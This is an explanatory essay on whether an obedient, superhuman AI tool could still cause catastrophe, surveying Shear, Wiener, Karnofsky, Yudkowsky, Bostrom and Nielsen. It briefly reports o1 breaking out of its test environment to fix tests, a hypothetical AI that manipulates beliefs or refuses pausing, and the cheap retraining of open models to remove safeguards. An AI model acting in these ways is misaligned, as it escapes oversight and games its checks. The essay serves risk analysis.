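# Why a powerful AI tool could be catastrophic even if people control it

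## What it means for a powerful AI to be a tool under human control

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) mostly aim to build systems that reliably do what people ask. The familiar worry is that they will fail, and that a very capable AI will pursue its own ends. A less familiar argument is that even if they succeed, an extremely powerful AI that faithfully carries out its operator's wishes could still cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe here means an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, with human extinction as the extreme case. According to this argument, the danger is that the operator would lack the judgement to direct such a powerful system well.

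The argument depends on defining a tool broadly, as any AI system that pursues only the goals its controller gives it, however capable it is. Such a system may work unattended for days and make its own plans. The controller is the person, group or institution whose instructions it carries out. Many writers use "tool" more narrowly, for software that advises and never acts, and much of the disagreement about tool AI comes from that difference.

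### One order and three failures

In *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Séb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, recalled a textbook example. Someone tells a robot to clean the room, and it cleans the room and puts the baby in the trash. Emmett Shear, who founded Twitch and now runs the AI company Softmax, replied that the person had given the robot only a description of a goal, from which the robot had to infer the goal itself. People do this so fast that they don't notice the step. It becomes noticeable in a party game where one player makes a peanut butter sandwich by following another's written instructions exactly, and ends up jamming a knife into the lid of an unopened jar.

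Technical alignment is an AI's ability to work out what its controller wants and reliably act on it. In Shear's example, a robot given a three-word instruction about a room must infer what state of the room the speaker has in mind, weigh that goal against the goals it already has, and know enough about the world to achieve it. A robot that throws out the baby has failed at the inference, and Shear attributes this to plain incompetence.

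Value alignment is the separate question of which goals an AI ought to serve. For the robot, this includes whose idea of a clean room should count and whether it should clean any room for anyone who asks. Krier doubts that a fixed list of commandments could ever settle such questions, because most people discover their goals as they go along. Shear and Krier also disagree about where the difficulty lies. Shear thinks people are much worse at technical alignment than at deciding what to tell a machine to do, while Krier thinks language models made much of instruction-following easier than researchers had expected.

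The order "clean the room" can end badly in three ways. First, the robot may understand the order but disobey it because it ranks another goal higher. Most writing about AI and extinction has focused on disobedience by a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at almost every cognitive task. Second, the robot may try to comply but misread the order, as with the baby.

In the remaining kind of failure, the robot does what its controller wants, but the controller wants something bad. Only this kind matters to the argument about obedient tools. Suppose the controller wants every old paper in the room gone, looks over the pile, and confirms the order, then learns a month later that the pile held the only proof that she owned the house. Or suppose the controller has killed someone in the room and wants no trace left. In both cases, the robot correctly inferred the controller's goal and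 achieved it. The first controller lacked foresight and the second wanted something wicked, so a more obedient robot would not have led to a better outcome.

The line between carrying out a bad wish and misreading a wish is not always sharp. A robot that knew the owner of the papers well would know that she also wanted to keep her house, and might reasonably count that as part of what she meant. The more of a person's considered wishes technical alignment includes, the fewer bad wishes will come from ignorance alone. But this broader definition still leaves the killer's wish, and wishes whose consequences neither the controller nor the machine can foresee.

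### From granted wishes to tool AI

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may be able to criticize it in principle but will do so only after the damage is done. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because he does not know the words that stop it. In Wiener's industrial version, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

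He returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), with a longer account of W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as a factory's payment for the death of their son. Wiener remarked that magic grants what people ask for, not what they intend or what they should have asked for. Unlike the example of the robot, this doesn't separate failing to get what one intends from intending the wrong thing. The couple got a result they never intended, whereas the owner of the bottle factory may have wanted exactly the maximum productivity he got.

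The 1964 book also comes closer than anything else in the early literature to the argument about obedient tools. Wiener described a boss who surrounds himself with meek subordinates and is delighted to replace them with machines, which will not question him even if his purposes are morally doubtful. Wiener thought people had so far got away with muddled purposes because they lacked the means to carry them out: "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly." People normally reach their goals by feedback, comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back in time. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished.

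The phrase "tool AI" comes from a later dispute. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that hoped to make a future superintelligence safe by giving it well-chosen goals. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the institute built such a system and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its proof of safety. He observed that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way.

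Karnofsky's alternative was software like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He illustrated the difference with two short programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool reports it along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. If told to clean the room, Karnofsky's tool would print a plan, and the parent would presumably strike out the line about the baby. The tool would not have saved the woman with the papers, because she would have read the plan and approved it.

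Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that producing the plan on the printout was the hard part. He listed four components that nobody yet knew how to build: one to work out what the user wants, one to predict the consequences of actions, one to search for plans, and one to explain the result. The last worried him as much as the others. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring an understandable answer creates another problem, because the program then chooses its words partly for their effect on the reader. Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally works by giving advice, since computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without a person's approval.

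The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these options in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises the chapter, an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own towards goals that may lie far in the future. An oracle would explain how to clean a room, a genie would clean it and stop, and a sovereign would run the household. Bostrom thought that each could more or less imitate the others, so the choice among them affects how people control the AI but leaves its ultimate power about the same. A genie might also describe what it will do before acting. Grace doubted that this preview would help much, because a short conversation can cover little of the future. To mention the right details, the genie would have to know which ones might upset its owner, yet be unsure whether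 they would.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, then argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that nobody would be content with tools in Karnofsky's sense. Branwen gave an economic reason and a technical one. The economic reason rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed, so competitors who remove the supervisor win. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, humans once won games by choosing among the computer's suggested moves, but by about 2007 the losing mistake increasingly came from the human.

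The technical reason is that acting makes a system smarter. A program that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more from fewer resources. Branwen added a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose not to act when acting doesn't help. He granted that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. *Tools want to become agents*, a brief post, points out that a controller's most effective resource is often the AI itself, so the best plan a tool can produce may well be to let the AI do the job.

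Branwen has been right on the commercial question. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them. Analysts still use purely assistive AI as a point of comparison, and the research organisation RAND has modelled the economics of a "Tool World" of such AI against an "Agent World" of systems that perform tasks autonomously. But an agent can still be a tool in the broad sense. A robot that cleans the room without showing anyone a plan is no longer a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but if it has no goal beyond the one its owner gave it, it is still a tool in the broad sense, and the owner's wish still decides what happens.

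Participants in this older debate noticed that an owner might wish for the wrong thing, but they mentioned it only briefly. Karnofsky allowed in half a sentence that programmers might correctly implement values that turned out to be catastrophic. Bostrom observed that someone might misuse an oracle that works as intended, and Branwen makes the same point at the end of a list. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concedes in a subordinate clause that owners could use an oracle in "selfish or destructive ways", then turns to whether the oracle itself is dangerous. These writers wanted to know whether a tool would stay a tool. The argument about obedient tools starts from the assumption that it will, and concerns the harm its owners could still cause with it.

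### Who wants advanced AI to remain a tool

The fullest recent case for tools is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. Aguirre argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and high intelligence. A system with all three at or above the level of the best humans could replace people wholesale, and he considers a superhuman one inherently uncontrollable. He therefore wants governments to prevent such systems from being built, mainly through hard caps on the computation used to train and run them.

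Aguirre would instead build systems that lack at least one of the three properties, or have them only in moderation. The mildest examples in the chapter *Engineering the future* are a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and need more care. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw and its alternative to a pet tiger, so he does not treat tools as harmless.

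For Aguirre, human control means that people stay closely involved and do not hand over the key decisions. When a system does act alone, he says, its makers must guarantee that it stays within set limits. Such a guarantee gives the probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He hopes that some properties, such as a human's ability to switch the system off, can be proved mathematically, though he admits that this is very ambitious.

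He thinks tools are enough because the world already has physicists, biologists and doctors who can do a great deal with better instruments. Cures will come later than they might have, which he considers a real loss. But a society can still get most of the benefits if it waits until it knows how to build stronger systems safely, whereas if it rushes, it may not get a chance to correct its mistakes.

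Aguirre also sees the problem with obedience. Today, a rich person who wants a chemical weapon has to persuade a team of chemists to commit an obvious crime. A capable AI tool would give a very wide range of people the same skill without the chemists' reluctance, a combination he calls "high capability plus high loyalty". He thinks better safeguards may well suffice if companies manage access responsibly, but that the most dangerous systems must not be released publicly, because users can remove the safeguards. In March 2025, he called such risks probably manageable as long as tools stayed comparable in power to the leading systems of the time, but the leading systems of late 2026 are far stronger.

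Krier said on The Cognitive Revolution that he sees no contradiction in a superintelligence remaining a tool. He regards AI systems as extensions of human agency, and thinks that people who ask how humanity will live alongside them are making something close to a category error. In his view, a model that prints "I'm hungry" is not in the same position as a hungry person, and he does not expect greater intelligence alone to change that. His confidence also rests on his view of how institutions keep power in check. Shear, who favours tools of less than human intelligence, told him that a superhuman tool would be dangerous even if it obeyed.

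Aguirre and Krier thus disagree on a factual question, whether people can keep control of an AI with superhuman abilities. The argument about obedient tools starts from Krier's view that they can. It grants the obedience of such a powerful system only for the sake of argument, because control over real AI systems has so far been imperfect. *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, describes how OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

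## The argument that a tool that obeys is still dangerous

About 47 minutes into a conversation with Séb Krier, Emmett Shear argued that a tool that obeys is still dangerous. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz first published the conversation as *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025). Shear and Krier had been debating whether an AI could be a being whose experiences matter morally. Their host, Erik Torenberg, asked whether Shear's approach would still make sense to someone who didn't care about that question. Shear granted Krier's view for the sake of argument and supposed that the AI is only a tool, feels nothing that matters, and becomes very powerful.

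According to the transcript on The Cognitive Revolution, Shear thought a powerful AI tool would be very dangerous even if it obeyed its owner, because human wishes "are not stable" with immense power behind them. He said everyone agrees that a tool that didn't obey would be dangerous. He didn't explain "not stable", which could mean that people change their minds, or that a wish may be harmless when nobody has the power to fulfil it but terrible when something grants it in full. For example, a driver stuck in traffic may sincerely want everyone else on the road to vanish, but the wish passes without harm because nobody can grant it.

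Shear added that wisdom and power usually rise together in people, since being smart makes a person a little wiser and a little more powerful. A tool breaks that link by supplying the intelligence from outside. Shear had made the same point to Patrick McKenzie in an interview recorded that July, Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, saying that superhuman power to build anything "doesn't come with the wisdom bonus".

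Shear also argued that unwise rulers have not already ruined everything because their power usually depends on many others listening to them. A mad king does harm, but eventually someone assassinates him or his subjects stop listening. A person with a superhuman tool needs no subjects, and even if she means well, her wisdom is as limited as everyone else's. If many people have such tools, Shear said, it "ends in tears". He compared this to handing everyone an atomic bomb, which is also a tool with no will of its own. He thought some tools should be built and guarded only by a whole society, and the most powerful should not be built at all.

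Shear then listed four cases and called three of them bad: a tool that nobody can control, a tool that someone can control, and a being that isn't aligned with people. The only good case, he said, is a being that "actually cares about us", because it would refuse a terrible request, as another person would.

He is less sweeping about tools than this list suggests. He wants companies to keep building tools less intelligent than humans and to get better at steering them, and he concedes that making an AI that cares is much harder. He told McKenzie that he would accept a law capping how powerful tools may become, which would provide some time. Yet he calls pausing AI "totally unrealistic and silly". These positions are hard to reconcile, because a cap below human level would stop much of what the leading companies are now doing.

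Krier never answered the claim that an obedient tool is still dangerous. When Shear finished, Torenberg asked him about research at his company, Softmax, and the two of them talked for the last quarter of an hour. The nearest thing to a reply is a post by Krier that a blog page, *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), reproduced later that month. In it, he rejects the picture of AI as a single entity or "Sand God". He says AI is alien only in the way that a stock market or a licensing office is. If he is right, its power will be spread across many institutions, full of people who can still refuse to cooperate. That would answer the worry that a mad king could control a powerful AI, but not the worry that giving such a tool to many people would be like handing out bombs.

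### The argument in six premises

Shear was speaking off the cuff, and his steps are easier to test when written out. He concludes that if people build superhuman tools that obey them, an irreversible disaster will eventually follow.

| | Premise | Part in the argument | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tool gives its controller more power as it becomes more capable, eventually more than any person or state has today. | Essential | Bottlenecks in industry or physics that keep even a superintelligence's plans slow and easy to block |
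| 2 | The controller's wisdom does not keep pace. | Supports premise 5 | Evidence that people who use very capable AI come to want better things and foresee more |
| 3 | Unwise people do limited harm today because great power needs other people's cooperation. | Explains why the disaster has not happened yet | A record showing that subordinates rarely refuse and that something else has prevented disaster |
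| 4 | An obedient tool removes the need for cooperation. | Essential | Tools that still need many people to run, supply or authorise them |
| 5 | Some controller will eventually want something disastrous, through malice or ignorance. | Essential | A way of choosing controllers, or of screening orders, that almost never fails |
| 6 | Some disasters cannot be undone. | Essential | For extinction, nothing; for lesser disasters, proof that societies recover |

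The argument depends most on the claim that a tool replaces the cooperation of other people. If that cooperation were still needed, a disastrous wish would usually go unfulfilled, as it does now. The argument also relies on irreversibility to move from saying that a disaster might happen to saying that one will happen sooner or later. If the chance of an irreversible disaster were 1 per cent a year and never fell, the chance of at least one within a century would be about 63 per cent. If the yearly chance fell quickly enough, because people learned or defences improved, the total chance might stay small for ever. Shear gives no reason to think the yearly chance would not fall.

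The claim that power grows with capability is also open to doubt. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take very seriously the prospect that one state could use superintelligence to dominate the rest, but they also report sceptics' arguments that even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes anything. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If rival states keep their deterrents, whoever controls the superintelligence would still have to bargain with them.

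Someone who could take things might still prefer to trade for them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy superintelligence that chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. The choice depends on its incentives, so the paper calls the usual inference from power and misalignment to doom incomplete. The model is about a disobedient AI, but its logic would apply equally to a greedy human who controls an obedient one. It gives no reason to expect safety from a controller who wants people dead or one who makes an honest mistake.

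Shear told McKenzie that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, didn't work because it eventually takes up two thirds of society, whereas a tool with human-level intelligence could watch everyone cheaply. In fact, the Stasi involved only a few per cent of East Germans, even counting its informants, and it lasted for four decades. Tyrants evidently need far fewer helpers than Shear suggests, so their need for cooperation is a weaker safeguard than he supposes. An obedient tool would remove that safeguard, but something else must also have helped to keep tyrants from doing worse.

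### An older version

The philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) had already argued in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* that human power was growing faster than human judgement. For most of the species' existence, people lived in societies small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their technology affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future. Persson and Savulescu hypothesise that human moral psychology is adapted to those conditions. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states became able to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. In the twenty-first, Persson and Savulescu expect perhaps millions of people to gain comparable power through biological weapons, nanotechnology, cyberterrorism or AI. They developed the case at length in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

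They also argue that harming people is easier than benefiting them to the same extent, a step that Shear leaves out. Any driver could plough into a crowd, but hardly anyone ever gets the chance to save as many lives. They compare a person's life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. The World Health Organization took from 1967 to 1977 to eradicate smallpox, which had killed 300 million people that century. Someone who released a modified strain at every major airport could kill as many in far less time.

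Persson and Savulescu call the most extreme harm Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. It has no beneficial counterpart, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. If they are right, a tool that multiplied everyone's power to help and to harm by the same factor would still make the world more dangerous.

However, the authors compare killing with saving in general. Survival depends on whether an attacker with a powerful tool can beat a defender who has one too, and the examples of the car and the house of cards offer little evidence about that. Their disease example is more relevant. They argue that even if vaccination were as easy as infection, an attacker could switch to another pathogen, such as Ebola, that the vaccine doesn't cover.

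In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris called Persson and Savulescu pessimistic "to the point of paranoia". Harris thinks that moral improvement must consist largely of better thinking. If clearer thinking does make people better, an AI tool that helps its controller think would make her wiser as well as more powerful. Harris also objected that incompetence and stupidity are dangerous, not just wickedness. Persson and Savulescu agreed, and said they had focused on malevolence to show the need for moral enhancement.

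They use "moral enhancement" to mean strengthening altruism and the sense of justice by genetic or other biological means. They turn to biology because they doubt that education will be enough. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as saying that moral enhancement must "balance" the growth in people's powers of action. They would improve the person who holds the power, whereas Shear would put the good judgement into the AI.

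### From tears to extinction

Shear's one literary example, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, which Wiener had also used, fits his argument poorly. A fully obedient broom would have stopped at the boy's first shout, so the story is partly about lost control. *Misalignment or misuse* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls an AI statically aligned if its goals match its controller's current goals, and dynamically aligned if they continue to match as the controller's goals change. The broom is only statically aligned, because it keeps fetching water after the boy wants it to stop.

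A dynamically aligned tool adjusts when its controller changes her mind, so unstable wishes are dangerous only when the tool works faster than she can reconsider and the result is permanent. To illustrate Shear's argument, the story would need a broom that stops the moment the boy shouts, after the water has already ruined every book in the house. In Goethe's version, the old sorcerer comes home and puts things right. The controller of the world's most powerful AI might have nobody above her who could do that.

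Even a permanent disaster can fall well short of extinction. In the passage with the mad king, Shear says only that things end in tears. About ten minutes later, he says that if people build a superhuman tool and try to steer it, "everyone will die", and adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky has written less about the case in which the steering works. He gives no argument between the two statements. To support the claim that everyone would die, one would have to explain how a single order, or a clash between orders, could reach every human on Earth, including isolated groups and people in shelters. One would also have to explain why everyone else would fail to stop it in time, and why anybody would give such an order when the controller would normally die too.

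A malicious controller usually wants something that requires living people, such as obedience, revenge on a particular group, or admiration, so malice is more likely to lead to tyranny than to extinction. A permanent worldwide tyranny would still be a catastrophe, because it would ruin humanity's prospects. Extinction through malice would require someone who wants everyone dead or is willing to risk killing everyone to make a threat. Such people are rare, so the danger they pose depends heavily on how many people control the tool.

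An ordinary person could cause a catastrophe by mistake. The controller Shear describes on The Cognitive Revolution is "well-meaning", although the episode's introduction attributes the danger to users with bad intentions. She might ask for a self-spreading vaccine, or for a weapon to deter a rival, and overlook a consequence that kills everyone. A good tool can help by predicting the consequence and warning her. The danger remains if neither she nor the tool can predict the consequence, or if she ignores the warning. A warning won't stop a murderer, and may only confirm that the plan will work.

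People can cause harm without malice or a mistaken order. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* distinguishes dangers that people create deliberately, like biological weapons, from those they allow through apathy, like climate change and antibiotic resistance. Obedient tools could easily produce more of the second kind. A million owners might each give a reasonable order and together exhaust a resource they all need, and there would be no single disastrous order for anyone to refuse.

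Shear also switches between one controller and many without saying so. The mad king is one man, but in the atomic bomb comparison everybody has the weapon. Rendall and colleagues describe how a single controller could emerge among states. No authority now stands above all states, but a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could put itself in that position. Everything would then depend on the judgement of one government or one person, with nobody left to push back. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human can be trusted with so much power.

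They add that if there are many controllers, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest. The physicist Michael Nielsen and the AI safety researcher Seth Herd have developed this version in more detail. The outcome then depends on the worst or unluckiest controller rather than the typical one, though the others also have tools to resist with. Measures against one danger tend to worsen the other. Restricting the tool to a single institution protects people from a lone murderer but makes a mad king possible, while handing out copies reduces the risk of a mad king but increases the risk from a lone murderer. Shear made much the same point to McKenzie, calling centralised control dystopian and its absence "wildly dangerous", and proposed that people stop making such systems tools at all.

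### An AI that can say no

Softmax is working on what Shear calls organic alignment, a name he takes from living things. He told McKenzie that a liver cell behaves well because it acts as part of a body, not because the immune system threatens it. The immune system catches the exceptions. Likewise, most people avoid crime because they care about those around them, and the police deal with the rest. Shear regards care as more basic than goals. To care about someone is to give that person's condition more weight and attention than other things.

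Shear doesn't think anyone can install care in an AI once and leave it alone, because families and countries keep changing and their members have to keep learning what the group needs. So he imagines hundreds of millions or billions of AIs, each growing up among particular people and attached to them first. Softmax trains AI agents in simulations where they cooperate, compete, form teams and break them up. It wants them to gain a general grasp of social life that it can later adapt to particular situations, much as developers train a language model on all kinds of text before teaching it to write emails. Shear expects AIs to reach an animal's level of care first, for instance in a digital guard dog that looks out for scams. He doesn't know whether anyone will ever build one with a person's level of care.

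This follows from the story of the mad king, because an obedient tool replaces the subordinate who might refuse an order, while a caring AI could itself refuse. Shear's model is the American army. He feels "pretty good" that most of its soldiers care more about America than about the chain of command, and would choose the country if the two conflicted. AI systems that developers train to refuse some requests are a more limited version of the same safeguard.

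They also show that Shear's four cases leave out systems that refuse certain orders without caring about anyone. Shear himself says there is no sharp line between tools and beings. He also approves of weaker tools, so his claim about the "only good outcome" can apply only to systems around or above human level.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest other possibilities even there. Developers could align an AI with everyone whose interests count morally, instead of with its owner. They could give it goals limited in time and space, or make it follow habits suited to particular situations without planning ahead. Or they could align it enough that it doesn't seize power but not enough for a tyrant to rely on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung show only that these options are conceivable, and they warn that partial alignment could fail in both ways, leaving the danger of a takeover while still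 allowing a single catastrophic misuse.

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) makes a more specific proposal, an AI whose own objective is to increase the total power that people have, without pushing that total to the extreme. This AI would be neither an obedient tool nor a companion that cares. Based on an analysis of simple situations and a learning experiment in a toy grid world, the paper suggests that such an AI might be safer than systems that maximise an outside reward. But it also notes that the AI might, as a side effect, manipulate what people believe, shift power from some of them to others, or sometimes refuse to let anyone pause it.

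An AI that decides for itself when to disobey could also be dangerous. Its refusals protect people only if it judges better than the person giving the order, and caring about people does not guarantee good judgement, as the terrible mistakes of devoted parents show. Shear says that nobody, himself included, is wise enough to direct immense power. His reasoning also applies to a caring AI that has the same power and acts on its own wishes. Such an AI might even be harder to stop than an obedient tool, because it could override people for what it believed was their own good.

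So it matters how good an AI's judgement could be. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic imagined choosing between what the company's model Claude 3 Opus would want if it knew more and thought longer, and what a median human would want under the same conditions. He called it a close call and said he would probably pick Claude, though he remained very worried about future systems. But by Shear's own standard, being about as good as a median human is nowhere near enough for a being with superhuman power.

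The change would still depend on human judgement. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, objected to Persson and Savulescu that the moral failings that make their remedy desirable would also prevent it from working. Shear faces a similar difficulty, because people of limited wisdom have to design the simulations and decide which AIs have turned out well. He can reply that parents raise children tolerably well despite their own failings, but children, unlike these AIs, don't become far more powerful than everyone else.

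Shear's best defence is that no single AI would have to be perfect. He told McKenzie that AIs raised this way would not be perfectly safe, but that if one went wrong there would be many others. On The Cognitive Revolution he pictures a good future in which some AIs become criminals and an AI police force tracks them down. This assumes that defenders can usually catch an attacker in time. But then decent people with obedient tools could probably catch a murderer who has one, and a world of such tools need not end in everyone's death. If defenders can't react in time, a single rogue among billions of caring AIs would be enough to kill everyone. Care would still make rogues rarer, but how much that helped would depend on how many there were and how much harm each could do before the others reacted.

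## How the risk grows with the number of people who hold the tool

A person with an obedient tool can threaten everyone only if something she can do with it could devastate the world. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if technology made such acts easy. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are helpful inventions, and some grey ones, which are moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Inventions can't be undone, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball by luck rather than by being careful.

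Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments might have closed physics departments and confiscated glass, but the secret would have leaked. Some people would then have used the method for revenge or extortion, or just to see what would happen.

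The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something almost everyone condemns. States also can't reliably cooperate when their own security is at stake. People's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them too.

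Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts global GDP by more than half for over a decade. That death toll would be more than a billion people, but far from extinction. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four ways in which a world could be vulnerable, and obedient tools could contribute to each.

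| Bostrom's example | What makes the world vulnerable | How obedient tools could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (type 1) | Anyone who wants mass destruction can cause it | A tool designs a weapon for whoever asks |
| Safe first strike (type 2a) | Powerful actors gain by using a devastating weapon | Each state fears that a rival's tool will strike first |
| Worse global warming (type 2b) | Many small harms add up to a disaster | Millions of owners give reasonable orders that together exhaust a resource |
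| Surprising strangelets (type 0), after an imagined physics experiment that destroys the planet | A technology hides a danger that nobody intends | Neither the controller nor the tool foresees a fatal side effect |

The number of people who control the tool matters most when it makes destruction easy. The more damage one act can do, the less easy it has to be to threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same work could produce a pathogen that kills billions in a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years, since groups such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo have already sought such weapons.

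### Recipes for ruin

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) applies Bostrom's hypothesis to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Nielsen calls a technology a recipe for ruin if it is cheap, easy to make and use, and able to end humanity or kill, say, more than 90 per cent of people. Bostrom's black balls also include expensive technologies. Nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, but Nielsen fears that an ASI would find one. He thinks people argue too much about whether an ASI would go rogue, because its power would be dangerous even if people controlled it.

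In Nielsen's central scenario, a doomsday cultist asks a superintelligence to design a virus that combines the worst traits of known diseases, and to help make and release it. Today's leading companies train their systems to refuse such requests. Nielsen expects these guardrails to fail as the technology spreads. Armies and many open-source developers won't accept a system that withholds dangerous truths. Even a well-guarded model is at risk once its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

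Developers who want a system to understand nature as deeply as possible have a fixed target and can measure their progress with experiments, but those who want it to refuse the right requests have to follow a social consensus that keeps shifting and that other groups reject. Knowledge of nature is also hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. People have used quantum mechanics to develop semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons.

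Nielsen thinks the best reply is that societies have usually dealt with dangers as they arose. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, for example, and use their own superintelligent systems to help. He expects this to work well for some time, but then to fail if new dangers appear faster than institutions can respond.

Nielsen claims that work on technical alignment may hasten the disaster. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This made ChatGPT polite enough to become very popular, which helped start the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen calls this market-supplied safety, meaning safety that companies pay for because it sells. He believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

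Nielsen advises people not to go into alignment because companies will always pay for plenty of it, but this weakens the charge that alignment researchers speed up the race. If companies would have found someone else to do the work anyway, one more researcher hardly makes a difference to its pace. The charge is stronger against the few who invented methods that companies might otherwise have lacked for years. It is weaker if a single organisation ends up with all the power, since the outcome then depends on whether that organisation can control its AI. When Nielsen's colleague Steve Byrnes raised that case, Nielsen accepted that alignment would matter there but maintained that it was still only one part of making superintelligence safe.

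The following year, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) moved from asking whether the world is vulnerable to asking how vulnerable it is, which he says varies with technology and institutions. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten the species. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026, he says, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller groups cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. People will never invent most possible technologies, so the institutions that guide research help determine which dangers anyone discovers.

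This makes Nielsen's position less fatalistic, though he still thinks it very likely that recipes for ruin exist. He compares guardrails on AI to an attempt to make matches that can't burn a house down. Societies control fire mainly through measures outside the match, such as building materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades. Nielsen wants similar protection against engineered diseases and calls it external alignment. It would probably involve a lot of surveillance, and he admits that nobody yet knows how to provide that without giving the watchers dangerous power.

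### The arithmetic of many controllers

A simple formula shows how access and defence combine. Let N be the number of controllers, p the chance that a given controller orders a catastrophic act in a given year, and s the chance that such an order succeeds. The chance that a given controller causes no catastrophe in a year is then 1 − ps. If the controllers act independently, the chance that the world gets through T years without a catastrophe is (1 − ps)^(NT), which is very close to exp(−NpsT) when ps is small.

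| Illustrative case | N | p | s | Orders expected per year | Chance of no catastrophe in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few controllers, weak defence | 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 78% |
| A million controllers, good defence | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 1 | 61% |
| A million controllers, excellent defence | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 99.5% |

Nobody has measured these numbers, but they show that a million people can be dangerous even if each is a thousand times less likely than a head of state to give the order and 99 orders in 100 fail. Better defence can make the same million people fairly safe. Because the formula multiplies N by s, cutting the number of controllers from a million to ten thousand would reduce the risk as much as making each order a hundred times less likely to succeed. Restricting access may help less in practice, because the people who work hardest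 to get around a restriction may be the most dangerous.

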